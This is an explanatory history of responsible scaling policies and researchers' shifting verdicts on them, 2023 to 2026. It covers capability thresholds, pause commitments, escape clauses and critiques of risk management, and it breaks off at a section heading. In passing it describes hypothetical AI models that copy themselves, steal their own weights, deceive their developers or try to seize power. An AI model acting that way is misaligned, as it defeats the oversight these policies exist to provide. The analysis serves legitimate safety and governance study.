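# How AI safety researchers' verdicts on responsible scaling policies changed, 2023 to 2026

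## What is a responsible scaling policy?

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which an AI company states which dangerous abilities in a model would require the company to add safeguards, and to stop training or releasing models until those safeguards are ready. "Scaling" means making models more capable, mostly by training them with more computing power. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and its main competitors followed with their own, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. People often call these documents "safety frameworks". No law required them in 2023, and the companies chose the danger levels themselves and kept the power to change the policies.

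Researchers who worry about AI catastrophes have argued about these policies ever since. Some hoped the policies would lead companies, and later governments, to halt development when it became dangerous. Others thought from the start that they were hollow or harmful. Many of these researchers have changed their verdicts, especially since Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in February 2026, and their arguments often depend on exactly what the early policies contained.

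### The conditional structure

The idea came from ARC Evals, a research group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and is now the nonprofit METR. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the group credited much of the design to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

A responsible scaling policy centres on a commitment that if a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y in place or delay. Under METR's outline, a company first names an ability that could lead to catastrophe. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which its current precautions would no longer be enough, and lists the safeguards that a model past the threshold would need. It tests its models with evaluations that should give warning before they reach the threshold. If the warning comes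 before the safeguards are ready, the company waits until they are.

METR's example was biological weapons. If a language model could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, its developer would need to make sure that no user could get that help. It would also need security good enough to stop anyone stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since a thief could run the model without restrictions. If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot protect the weights, it must secure them as well as it can and build no further models with that ability until its security improves.

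METR recognized that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested that a policy could include what people now call an escape clause, which would let a developer keep scaling if it judged the risk from others unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including pressing hard for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities explicitly that its own scaling was no longer safe.

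### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous pathogens. In its first RSP, Anthropic (2023) put a chess program at ASL-1 and its own Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous knowledge but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. It did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

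A model would move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. By catastrophe, Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would also move to ASL-3 if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

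Anthropic set a numerical threshold for self-copying. It listed five sample tasks, including writing a worm that spreads across badly protected computers and building a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to collect customers' access keys. Each task was meant to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Anthropic set no such number for misuse. It was still working out with biosecurity experts what to measure, and it conceded that threat models were in dispute. The misuse threshold therefore depended on a judgement about what "substantially" means, which became a serious problem once models got close to it.

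At this stage, Anthropic classed a model by what it could do after extra training that cost less than 1% as much as the original run. Refusals did not count in the model's favour because Anthropic reasoned that anyone who stole the weights could cheaply train the refusals away.

ASL-3 then required two sets of safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its security strong enough that criminals and terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the weights, and states could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, could use the model, leading experts had to spend dozens of hours per topic trying to get seriously dangerous help from it, and fail. Anthropic also promised to detect misuse automatically and keep records of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days.

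A model can gain a dangerous ability between two tests. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) and also every three months. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level that worried it. Suppose that level is reached at 600 units, so the warning is meant to come at 100. A model that showed no warning signs at 99 units would be tested again by 396, so the warning could come late but would still come before 600.

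If the ASL-3 security was ready when an alarm went off, Anthropic would activate it and carry on training. If not, it would pause training and check whether the test was too sensitive. If the alarm was false, Anthropic would write a better test and amend the policy before resuming; otherwise, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already gone past the limit, Anthropic would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them.

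Much of the later disagreement concerns one sentence near the start of the document. Anthropic wrote that following the ASL scheme implies that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of ..." whenever its ability to scale exceeds its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause.

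Anthropic could envisage loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. It did not accept ordinary competition as an excuse, and in a footnote it rejected the idea that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would make the same risk acceptable in its own. Amendment was a broader way out, since the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in the company.

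### How the idea spread

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in which it acknowledged RSPs and linked to the ARC Evals post. The framework graded four kinds of risk from low to critical: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's autonomy. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards, and would develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. These conditions worked the same way as Anthropic's, except that they applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas an ASL threshold concerns the model's raw ability.

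Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called their thresholds Critical Capability Levels and promised "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model was approaching one. They used softer language, calling the framework "exploratory" and not mentioning a pause. A model that set off a warning would get a mitigation plan that took account of "the overall balance of benefits and risks".

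Four days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, the idea spread well beyond the three companies. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Some of them missed that deadline. Each company would define its own risk thresholds, with input from governments and others as appropriate, and committed "not to develop or deploy" a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below them.

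Williams and Freund count eleven companies besides Anthropic that had adopted frameworks by 2026 (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Companies also revised their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP alone. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind published its second version in February 2025 and sharpened the definitions again that September (Google DeepMind, 2025).

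In 2026 OpenAI reached its highest threshold. The company disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) covered the response, which included another rewrite of the framework. OpenAI confirmed the critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026).

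### Promise, plan or draft law

Whether a company has honored its policy depends on what kind of document one takes the policy to be. The early texts support at least three interpretations.

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) could be a binding promise that a company keeps even when doing so is against its interests. That is the natural reading of "we commit to pause", and Anthropic encouraged it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the UK government, the company said it was adopting its protocols unilaterally and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable part. A year later, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opened by describing the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. As Williams and Freund point out, however, under a footnote in the 2024 version, Anthropic might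 lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent ones. A careful reader could have found this condition, but it was easy to miss.

A policy could also be a statement of current plans. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its framework would evolve, though it expected most updates to be incremental. OpenAI called its framework "a living document" on the first page, and Anthropic (2026) used the same phrase to explain its third version. A company that publishes a plan may change it, but owes the public an accurate account of what it is doing and fair notice of any changes.

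The policy could also be a draft for future law. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and described RSPs as a testbed for later rules, including regulation. In October 2023 it edited its post to clarify that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, because some readers had worried that the post could be read that way. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive also called RSPs "a prototype" for regulation, but said he did not want Anthropic's text written literally into statute (Amodei, 2023). Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, thought the decisive step was for governments to see the policies working at the companies and turn them into hard regulation.

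These readings lead to different judgments when, for example, a company deletes its commitment to pause. Someone who relied on the policy as a promise has a grievance, even if the company had good reasons. Someone who saw it as a plan will ask whether the new plan is better and whether the company was open about the change. Someone who wanted it to serve as a draft law may care less about the deletion than about what legislators did in the meantime. Many people held more than one of these views, which is partly why they have talked past each other.

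### Who has been judging

The people in this debate fall into rough groups, though many have moved between them. Some work at the AI companies. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, helped draft the company's first RSP. Karnofsky, who helped METR frame the idea in 2023, later led work on the third version of Anthropic's policy.

Others work at independent organisations that test models or study how companies govern them. METR, which Beth Barnes founded, is the most important of these here. Williams and Freund belong to another, the Centre for the Governance of AI. METR is not entirely independent of Anthropic, which thanked it for "substantial advice" on the first RSP.

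The outside critics have less in common. Some want an immediate halt to the development of more powerful models, and others accept the idea of conditional rules but think the companies wrote bad ones. Supporters and critics took sides quickly. A LessWrong forum topic page by elifland (2023), *Responsible Scaling Policies*, lists Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* directly above the critic Siméon Campos's *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*.

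### Turning points

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first RSP |
| 26 September 2023 | METR, then ARC Evals, publishes its general account of RSPs |
| November 2023 | Dario Amodei presents Anthropic's RSP at the UK AI Safety Summit |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
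| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul |
| 15 October 2024 | The second version of Anthropic's RSP takes effect |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes version 2.0 of its framework |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI publishes a rewritten Preparedness Framework |
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 safeguards for the first time |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind updates its framework again |
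| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic releases version 3.0 of its RSP, without the commitment to pause |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds Tracked Capability Levels to its framework |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI discloses that it cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some training and a rewrite of its framework |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI designates Astra its first model at the Critical threshold |

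## What did supporters expect in 2023?

Most of the people who argued for responsible scaling policies in the autumn of 2023 were worried about AI. Two of the most prominent, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, wrote that in an ideal world everyone would immediately stop building more powerful models. They doubted that everyone would agree to this, and hoped that conditional commitments at a few companies would lead to laws binding every company.

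Most of the supporters had ties to the companies or to the organisation behind the idea. Evan Hubinger, who wrote *RSPs are pauses done right*, researched AI safety at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team, ARC Evals, became independent as METR that December. Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and had spent months encouraging companies to adopt RSPs. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

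Karnofsky made the early case for responsible scaling policies most fully a year later, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He had joined the think tank that April, as he announced in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024).

### Why not demand a pause at once?

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for at least six months. Hubinger welcomed such campaigns but thought they gave companies and governments nothing definite to enact. Anyone who wants a pause, rather than a permanent stop, presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, for example that a company can show its model is not deceiving it. Hubinger advised writing that condition into an RSP and campaigning for the RSP.

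He sympathised with people who wanted a stop with no such condition, but did not think it was realistic yet, because it would make companies and governments give up value they already had. An RSP threatened only future value, which people give up more easily. He thought even a full stop would most likely come through RSPs whose thresholds were essentially impossible to meet.

Hubinger acknowledged a gap in this argument. He distinguished tests of whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried from tests of whether it would try. He thought researchers could do the first kind reliably with enough careful engineering. Nobody knew how to do the second kind, which would probably require understanding what goes on inside a model. So he wanted every RSP to leave the safety test for models capable of seizing power explicitly unspecified until researchers had invented one. Companies that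 paused because of such models could not resume until then. Hubinger saw this as an advantage, since companies would have to move resources from scaling into the missing science or remain paused. The plan would work only if nobody substituted an easier test.

Karnofsky went further than Hubinger in endorsing a pause. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon and in roughly the current way. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a regulation-backed global pause on making AI more capable in general, on building more of the chips used for large training runs, and on the algorithmic research that would help. He thought the pause might last decades, perhaps with small steps forward along the way.

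He worried about getting only a partial version of this. Governments might ban large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended or someone found a way around it. Or some countries might pause and researchers might move to others. He was unsure how bad these outcomes would be. He thought a US law against training runs larger than the current ones would probably be good if it had broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought an executive order would be bad if the next president would probably cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

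In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that developers were not prepared to work with very powerful systems and would eventually need to pause if protective measures did not improve. But he thought the risk at the time was low enough that a company could defensibly continue if it had a good plan for noticing and reacting to danger. He was ambivalent about pausing large training runs only in the West, because developers could catch up quickly afterwards if chip production continued, and the work might meanwhile move to places with laxer rules.

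ARC Evals moved towards these positions during October. Its original September text, preserved in the forum copy *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices* (2023), called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" and a "pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted moratoriums and people who thought it too early to worry. After readers complained, the group dropped both phrases. It now wrote that good RSPs, widely adopted, would significantly reduce risk compared with "business as usual", which is a more modest claim because almost any precaution looks good by that comparison. It added that it did not consider conditional pauses a good substitute for an immediate global pause, if the world could reliably achieve one.

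### Agreement without agreeing about the risk

The supporters' main political argument was that people could support an RSP without first agreeing on how dangerous AI was. If dangerous abilities are close, an RSP will soon force a company to add safeguards or stop. If they are decades away, it requires little more than some testing. METR noted, however, that this argument holds only if the tests are accurate.

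Karnofsky believed that people with different views on AI could all support pausing under certain conditions. Some thought the risks he feared were far off or ridiculous. Others took the risks seriously but expected safety research to keep up, helped by access to more capable models. A third group thought it mattered more for the US to stay ahead of other countries. He expected that a broad coalition would find it easier to get well-designed regulation. He was not very worried that the first conditions might be wrong, because people could revise them once they had agreed that the world needed to prepare for a pause at all.

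Karnofsky was describing a compromise with people who were all less worried than he was. It did not include those who wanted an immediate halt, and some of them objected within weeks.

Hubinger also expected safety advocates to gain political influence from early successes, even from RSPs with obvious holes. He drew on the finding that US presidents gain influence by winning votes in Congress. He thought it hardly mattered which dangerous abilities companies tested for first. He expected most of them to rise together as models improved, so companies could begin with whatever policymakers found easiest to understand, and change course if the abilities turned out not to be correlated. Assuming that abilities rise together is risky for anyone designing tests. If they don't, a company that watches closely for help with biological weapons could miss a model that is mainly good at hacking.

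### What a good commitment would look like

Karnofsky's 2024 paper has the most concrete example of such a commitment. He imagined a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the "tripwire", his word for a capability threshold, if it could advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that causes a catastrophe. Its developer would then need much the same safeguards as in METR's bioweapons example, but a developer that could not provide them should not even keep the model.

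It is hard to find out whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty using a harmless pathogen, but such studies are slow and expensive. Karnofsky also described having a human expert stand in for a future model and advise novices over Slack, which would show where advice helps most and supply material for quicker tests. Most companies in 2024 used much cheaper tests, such as sets of questions about biology and chemistry.

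These tests are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably not much use as an expert adviser, so a low score can show that it is well short of the tripwire. A high score is much less informative, because a model might answer every question correctly and still be of little help to a novice in a laboratory. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer, as Anthropic's policy did, and warned that it would probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model had passed the tripwire.

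Supporters expected the policies to be useful inside companies well before any model reached a threshold. A company that expects to reach one in two years, for example, can work backwards to decide how many security engineers to hire now. Anthropic's chief executive gave some evidence of this in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. He said he had spent 10–20% of his time on the RSP for three months, and one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs. The security, misuse and interpretability teams had needed to increase hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. He also said that missing a safety deadline would directly affect whether Anthropic could keep training models and ship products on time. Anthropic was describing its own good behaviour, but a policy with no effect would not lead to extra hiring.

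Christiano gave Anthropic's first policy a mixed review. He liked that specific test results would lead to specific actions, and thought it well over 90% likely that the ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. But he called the tests "extremely rough" and objected that nobody had worked out the audits outsiders would need to trust Anthropic's security, and that Anthropic could change the policy with only publication and its board's approval. In the discussion below his post, he added that he would have voted for a lower threshold or for stricter protections on existing models.

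### From tests to law

The four accounts give the same explanation of how the policies would reduce risk. Researchers would develop tests that can detect dangerous abilities, and a few companies would promise to act on the results. Other companies would copy them until the practice became normal in the industry, with common standards and outside auditors. Governments would then make it compulsory.

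METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would compare and criticise the policies, while the companies found out which parts worked. Eventually, regulators would be able to start from practices that had already been tested and hire experienced people. METR did not want regulators simply to copy the companies' rules, since outsiders would probably want stricter ones.

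Hubinger thought governments might act at that point because they were good at dealing with a situation in which 80% of companies had committed to safety standards and the other 20% were "charging ahead recklessly". The obvious answer, in his view, was to make everyone follow the standards. People at Anthropic also hoped that competitors would follow. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan expressed that hope in City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a 'race to the top' in AI safety*, and Amodei also spoke of a "race to the top" at the summit a few days later. Amodei wanted governments to take the best parts of each company's policy and turn them into testing and auditing regimes.

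In September 2024 Karnofsky gave a rough timeline. He expected more companies, and perhaps governments, to publish commitments over the next one to two years. After that, attention could shift to formal industry standards and third-party audits. The practices might "imaginably" be mature enough for standards, and for regulation based on them, as soon as about autumn 2026. Until then, he thought it was probably too early for lawmakers to prescribe specific commitments, though they could encourage companies to write them.

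The authors did not place equal weight on every link.

| Author | Tests | Company policies | Industry norm | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Essential; a good RSP needs reliable warnings | A useful first step | Hoped for | Needed, because voluntary commitments would be insufficient |
| Hubinger | Essential, including a kind not yet invented | "Basically necessary as a first step" | Needed from as many companies as possible | Essential |
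| Karnofsky | Important but immature | A good compromise | Long-run success probably depends on outside auditors | Essential |
| Christiano | Important; results should trigger set actions | Helpful | Wanted pressure on other companies to match Anthropic | Essential, and eventually international |

Everyone in the table thought company policies would not be enough without law, but they differed on what would follow if the law never came. Christiano supported RSPs partly because he believed they made effective regulation more likely, and wrote that he would have "significant reservations" if he thought they made it harder. Karnofsky expected governments to treat the companies' policies as a minimum if there was strong political support for regulation. If there was not, he thought it would still be a major benefit for industry standards to include conditional pauses, so on his view RSPs could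 be worth having even if Congress never passed a law.

Karnofsky saw a risk that governments would decide the companies' promises made regulation unnecessary, or would merely write those promises into law. He proposed that supporters be open about what they really wanted. He thought the risk was fairly low, and was uncomfortable with opposing an improvement just because people might mistake it for a solution. The risk depends on how politicians respond to voluntary promises, and neither he nor the other supporters offered much evidence about that. Christiano admitted that he was no expert on it, and relied on his impression that people who knew more about policy broadly agreed with him.

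### The tenfold reduction

Christiano suggested that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, could cut the risk by a large factor, "perhaps a 10x reduction". He expected that in most cases clear signs of dangerous abilities would appear before a catastrophe, and thought that realistic requirements would then lead developers to either manage the danger or pause. But a tenfold cut would still leave a 1% risk of extinction if the risk started at 10%. He conceded that people could reasonably object to calling that "responsible" when private companies were the cause, and he doubted that "responsible scaling policy" was the right name.

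One commenter called the figure "wild", arguing that the outcome depends mostly on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and that a pause of a few years would not help much if this is extremely hard. They guessed that even a strong international treaty would lower the chance of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%.

Christiano replied that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development". His very good policies would require a much longer pause if the safety problem proved very hard, and he assumed export controls against countries that refused to join. Regulators would need consistent standards that classified systems as unsafe in more than 90% of the cases where they really were, but they would not need to identify safe systems perfectly. This partly explains the number, because if the whole world stopped in nine out of ten dangerous cases,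 roughly a tenth of the danger would remain.

Another commenter pointed out that regulation can have very large effects, giving the example of fatal workplace accidents, which are much rarer in the Netherlands than in the United States. The sceptic raised their estimate of the reduction only slightly, from about 1.15 times to about 1.25 times. Christiano still strongly disagreed with the sceptic's view that a pause of many years, with perhaps a thousand times more effort on safety, would achieve little, but neither had data that could settle the question.

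The tenfold figure was one researcher's judgement about an enforced international system that did not exist. Christiano wrote only that policies like Anthropic's actual RSP "meaningfully reduce risk", by creating urgency about protective measures and making a pause more likely if those measures were late.

### What if competitors kept going?

METR proposed an escape clause to deal with careless competitors. It would let a company keep scaling as a last resort, but the company would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits to scaling for every developer, including itself.

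METR also wanted the company to state clearly that AI systems, including its own, posed catastrophic risks that were immediate and not hypothetical, and to accept accountability for going ahead. In METR's sample wording, which Karnofsky reprinted in 2024, the company calls this "a dire situation" and promises to seek advice from the US government. METR did not include the general public among the people to tell, although a company could hardly admit this to its whole staff and expect it to stay secret.

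To use the clause, a company would have had to admit that it had crossed from safe to unsafe. That would have been embarrassing, and it would have warned governments that something was badly wrong. But this only works if the company's tests are clear enough for it to know when it has crossed that line.

Karnofsky also gave a shorter version in his 2024 paper, under which a company may stop following its commitments if a developer that does not follow them is close to building more capable models. This version does not require anyone to admit anything, though Karnofsky referred readers to METR's stricter wording for detail. He hoped that such a situation was not imminent, because he expected a small number of developers who had shown interest in such commitments to build the next generation of leading models.

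### Did anyone expect a company to stop on its own?

Christiano believed that even early policies made a pause more likely, and he wanted developers to plan seriously for one, although the aim was never to need it. METR asked whether a developer was "prepared to pause". It thought some abilities, such as automating AI research, might call for an indefinite pause, because adequate protection could depend on scientific advances whose timing nobody could predict. Its escape clause shows that it did not expect a company to hold back regardless of what its competitors did.

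In Hubinger's story, companies begin by committing to stop, but the long halt comes near the end, after governments have made the rules compulsory. He presented this as one way things could go well, not as a prediction. In early 2025, a reviewer on the LessWrong forum complained that voluntary RSPs were unlikely to make companies pause until they were reasonably safe, and that his post's title implied otherwise. Hubinger answered that government regulation was the second step of his plan. The reviewer accepted that the post emphasised regulation, but still thought the title was misleading.

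Karnofsky seems to have expected the least from companies acting alone. He wrote in 2024 that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalled that a substantial voluntary pause had not been a core goal. His 2023 post is consistent with that, since he presented agreement on conditional pausing mainly as a way to get better regulation. But he did not say explicitly in that post that companies would probably keep going without such regulation.

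Amodei was much less guarded at the summit in November 2023. He told the governments there that if a system showed certain dangerous capabilities, "we will not deploy it or train more powerful models" until certain safeguards were in place. He mentioned no exception for competition.

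## Why did some safety researchers object at once?

By the end of October 2023, six weeks after Anthropic published its policy, other people who feared an AI catastrophe had raised many objections to it. Some liked the idea of conditional commitments and wanted companies to write better ones. Others wanted stricter government rules, which they worried the companies' policies would impede, or wanted everyone to stop building more powerful models. Many of their complaints overlapped, and the policies' supporters conceded a surprising number of them.

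### No limit on the risk

In a dangerous industry, companies or regulators normally start by setting a limit on how likely a given harm may be. They then look systematically for what could go wrong, estimate each risk, and reduce it until it is below the limit. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Siméon Campos (2023) complained that METR and Anthropic had skipped the first step. Campos had spent about ten months helping to write AI standards, and later rated the companies' policies with his organisation SaferAI. His model was nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to keep the theoretical rate of core damage below once in 10,000 years. The best operating plants have a rate about a hundred times lower.

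A hypothetical example shows how to derive a capability threshold from such a limit. Suppose society will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone steals a model and causes a catastrophe with it. If the company's security leaves a 1 in 20 chance of theft each year, the threshold is the point at which a stolen model would have a 1 in 500 chance of leading to catastrophe. For a more dangerous model with a 1 in 50 chance, the company would have to cut the annual chance of theft to 1 in 200. Anyone who thinks the threshold is wrong can say which number they dispute.

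METR and Anthropic started from abilities that seemed worrying. One of METR's examples was a model that would let most people with a life sciences degree do as well at developing a bioweapon as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked why it should be most of them, and whether it would be fine if only 10% could. Anthropic had also written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive by itself in the real world or to steal its own weights. Campos noted that this could mean a chance of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He thought the first two were alarming and doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate the third. If a model did survive by itself or steal its weights, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

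He objected to the word "responsible" for a similar reason. He had asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year, and reported answers above 1% and as high as 5%. He wrote that if a company could not rule out a 1% risk, the adequate name would be "catastrophic scaling".

These figures came from an informal poll of acquaintances, and other worried researchers thought ASL-3 much less dangerous. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The world's survival since then does little to show who was right, because even with a 5% annual risk, the chance of surviving this long would be more than 90%. But the disagreement supports Campos's complaint that Anthropic had called its safeguards appropriate to the risk without estimating the risk. He expected the objection that the risk was too poorly understood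 to quantify, and answered that nuclear engineers had faced the same difficulty in the 1970s and had become better at estimating risk by trying.

Campos did not want to throw everything away. He praised METR's safety margins and Anthropic's list of safeguards, and proposed changes that the companies could make quickly:

- Call the documents "voluntary safety commitments", and say at the top that they are not a recommendation for public policy.
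- Point readers to another document that sets out which measures would be sufficient.
- Have an independent body choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts to estimate, for ASL-3 systems, the chances of theft by particular states, of misuse, and of an accident before the ASL-4 tests give warning.
- Publish the panel's method and, where safe, its results.

### The ideal policy and the real one

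In a comment under Hubinger's post, the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil called it the clearest account of RSPs so far, but was still "pretty disappointed" with the approach. In a good RSP, he wrote, the company would name its tests, say which score would make it stop and which would let it resume, explain why its safeguards should work, and have some answer to a competitor that published a watered-down policy. He thought that what existed was mostly promises to work things out later. He feared that policymakers would hear about the good version and come away with "a misleadingly positive impression" of the real one.

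Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, replied that ARC Evals and Anthropic were not being reckless, because nobody yet knew how to write the kind of policy Wasil wanted. Wasil agreed, and said the two organizations should tell governments exactly that. If nobody could write a good enough RSP, he wanted them to say that the race was awful and that the world might need to pause for decades. Hubinger agreed that RSP supporters should welcome a moratorium or a licensing regime. He said he had deliberately described a scenario in which things went well, so that people could work towards it.

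Wasil also claimed that Anthropic had not made clear when it would actually pause. A defender of the policy called this patently false and quoted its commitment to pause and its ASL-3 security rules. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, sided with Wasil. He saw the security rules as a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, regardless of what its models did, and he could not imagine Anthropic wanting to scale and being unable to. The defender answered that the order mattered, since Anthropic could reach ASL-3 before it finished the checklist, but conceded that this was a relatively weak commitment to pause. At one point a prediction market gave a 35% chance that the security rules would make Anthropic pause for at least a month, which made Wasil think the rules might be more concrete than he had supposed.

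*What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023) is a written dialogue between Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. Both agreed that a great deal depended on ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined. Habryka called this gap an IOU. Greenblatt gave about a 60% chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 tests and some specific safeguards within two years, if no model reached ASL-3 first. Habryka roughly agreed, but worried about the other 40%. In that case, the policy would have persuaded many people to stop pressing Anthropic and won it the support of leading safety researchers, in exchange for something that never appeared.

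Habryka and Greenblatt agreed more easily about the name. Habryka thought "responsible scaling policy" implied that companies could scale responsibly and should keep scaling by default. He also objected to METR's definition, under which an RSP specifies what a developer is prepared to handle safely, because a company can only say what it *thinks* it can handle. Greenblatt agreed that METR should add the word "claim". Zvi Mowshowitz called Habryka's objection an important nitpick in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Habryka suggested the name "conditional pause commitments". Greenblatt preferred it too, though he noted that it left out the safeguards, and he did not think a bad name did much harm.

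### Who would hold a company to its own rules?

A company that writes its own policy can also rewrite it or interpret it loosely when it becomes burdensome. Joe Collman, another commenter under Hubinger's post, warned that safety researchers might get something in place that they believed implied a later pause, then find that the companies interpreted it differently and continued with government support. Hubinger called this a serious concern and one reason he wanted the public to scrutinise the policies. Collman also wanted companies to define their higher safety levels immediately, since a company that waits can choose a definition it can meet. Hubinger thought any definition written in 2023 would be too easy to game.

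Habryka saw a conflict between using an RSP as an honest forecast of what the company expected to do and using it to bind the company. He had the impression that people treated RSPs as promises a company could not take back, and guessed that companies would therefore avoid promising anything important. Greenblatt thought it was mostly good that a company would find it hard to weaken its policy. He saw no problem with one document containing both firm rules and tentative guesses, as Anthropic's did.

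Greenblatt expected three groups to hold Anthropic to its word: the Long-Term Benefit Trust, ARC Evals, and employees who sincerely wanted a good policy. He thought, but wasn't sure, that the Trust had to approve changes to the RSP. In fact, the board only had to consult it. Habryka doubted the Trust because a large enough majority of shareholders could overrule it, and Anthropic had not said how large. He also noted that most people working on AI safety already worked for the companies building the most advanced systems. Greenblatt suggested that Habryka withhold his endorsement until Anthropic delivered on ASL-4. Habryka said he could, but that his endorsement might not count for much within a few years. Both wanted safety staff at the companies to write down in advance what would make them quit publicly.

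Campos thought METR's escape clause gave companies an even easier way out. He called it the "white knight clause" because it lets a company race ahead on the grounds that it is safer than its rivals. He argued that every company believes this about itself. He also wrote that a state that had let things get so bad that it needed a white knight was unlikely to deter one by asking it to justify itself. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version. Wasil, who was otherwise harsh about the RSP, thought Anthropic was right to admit that it might break its policy if someone more reckless was about to cause a catastrophe.

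### What tests cannot show

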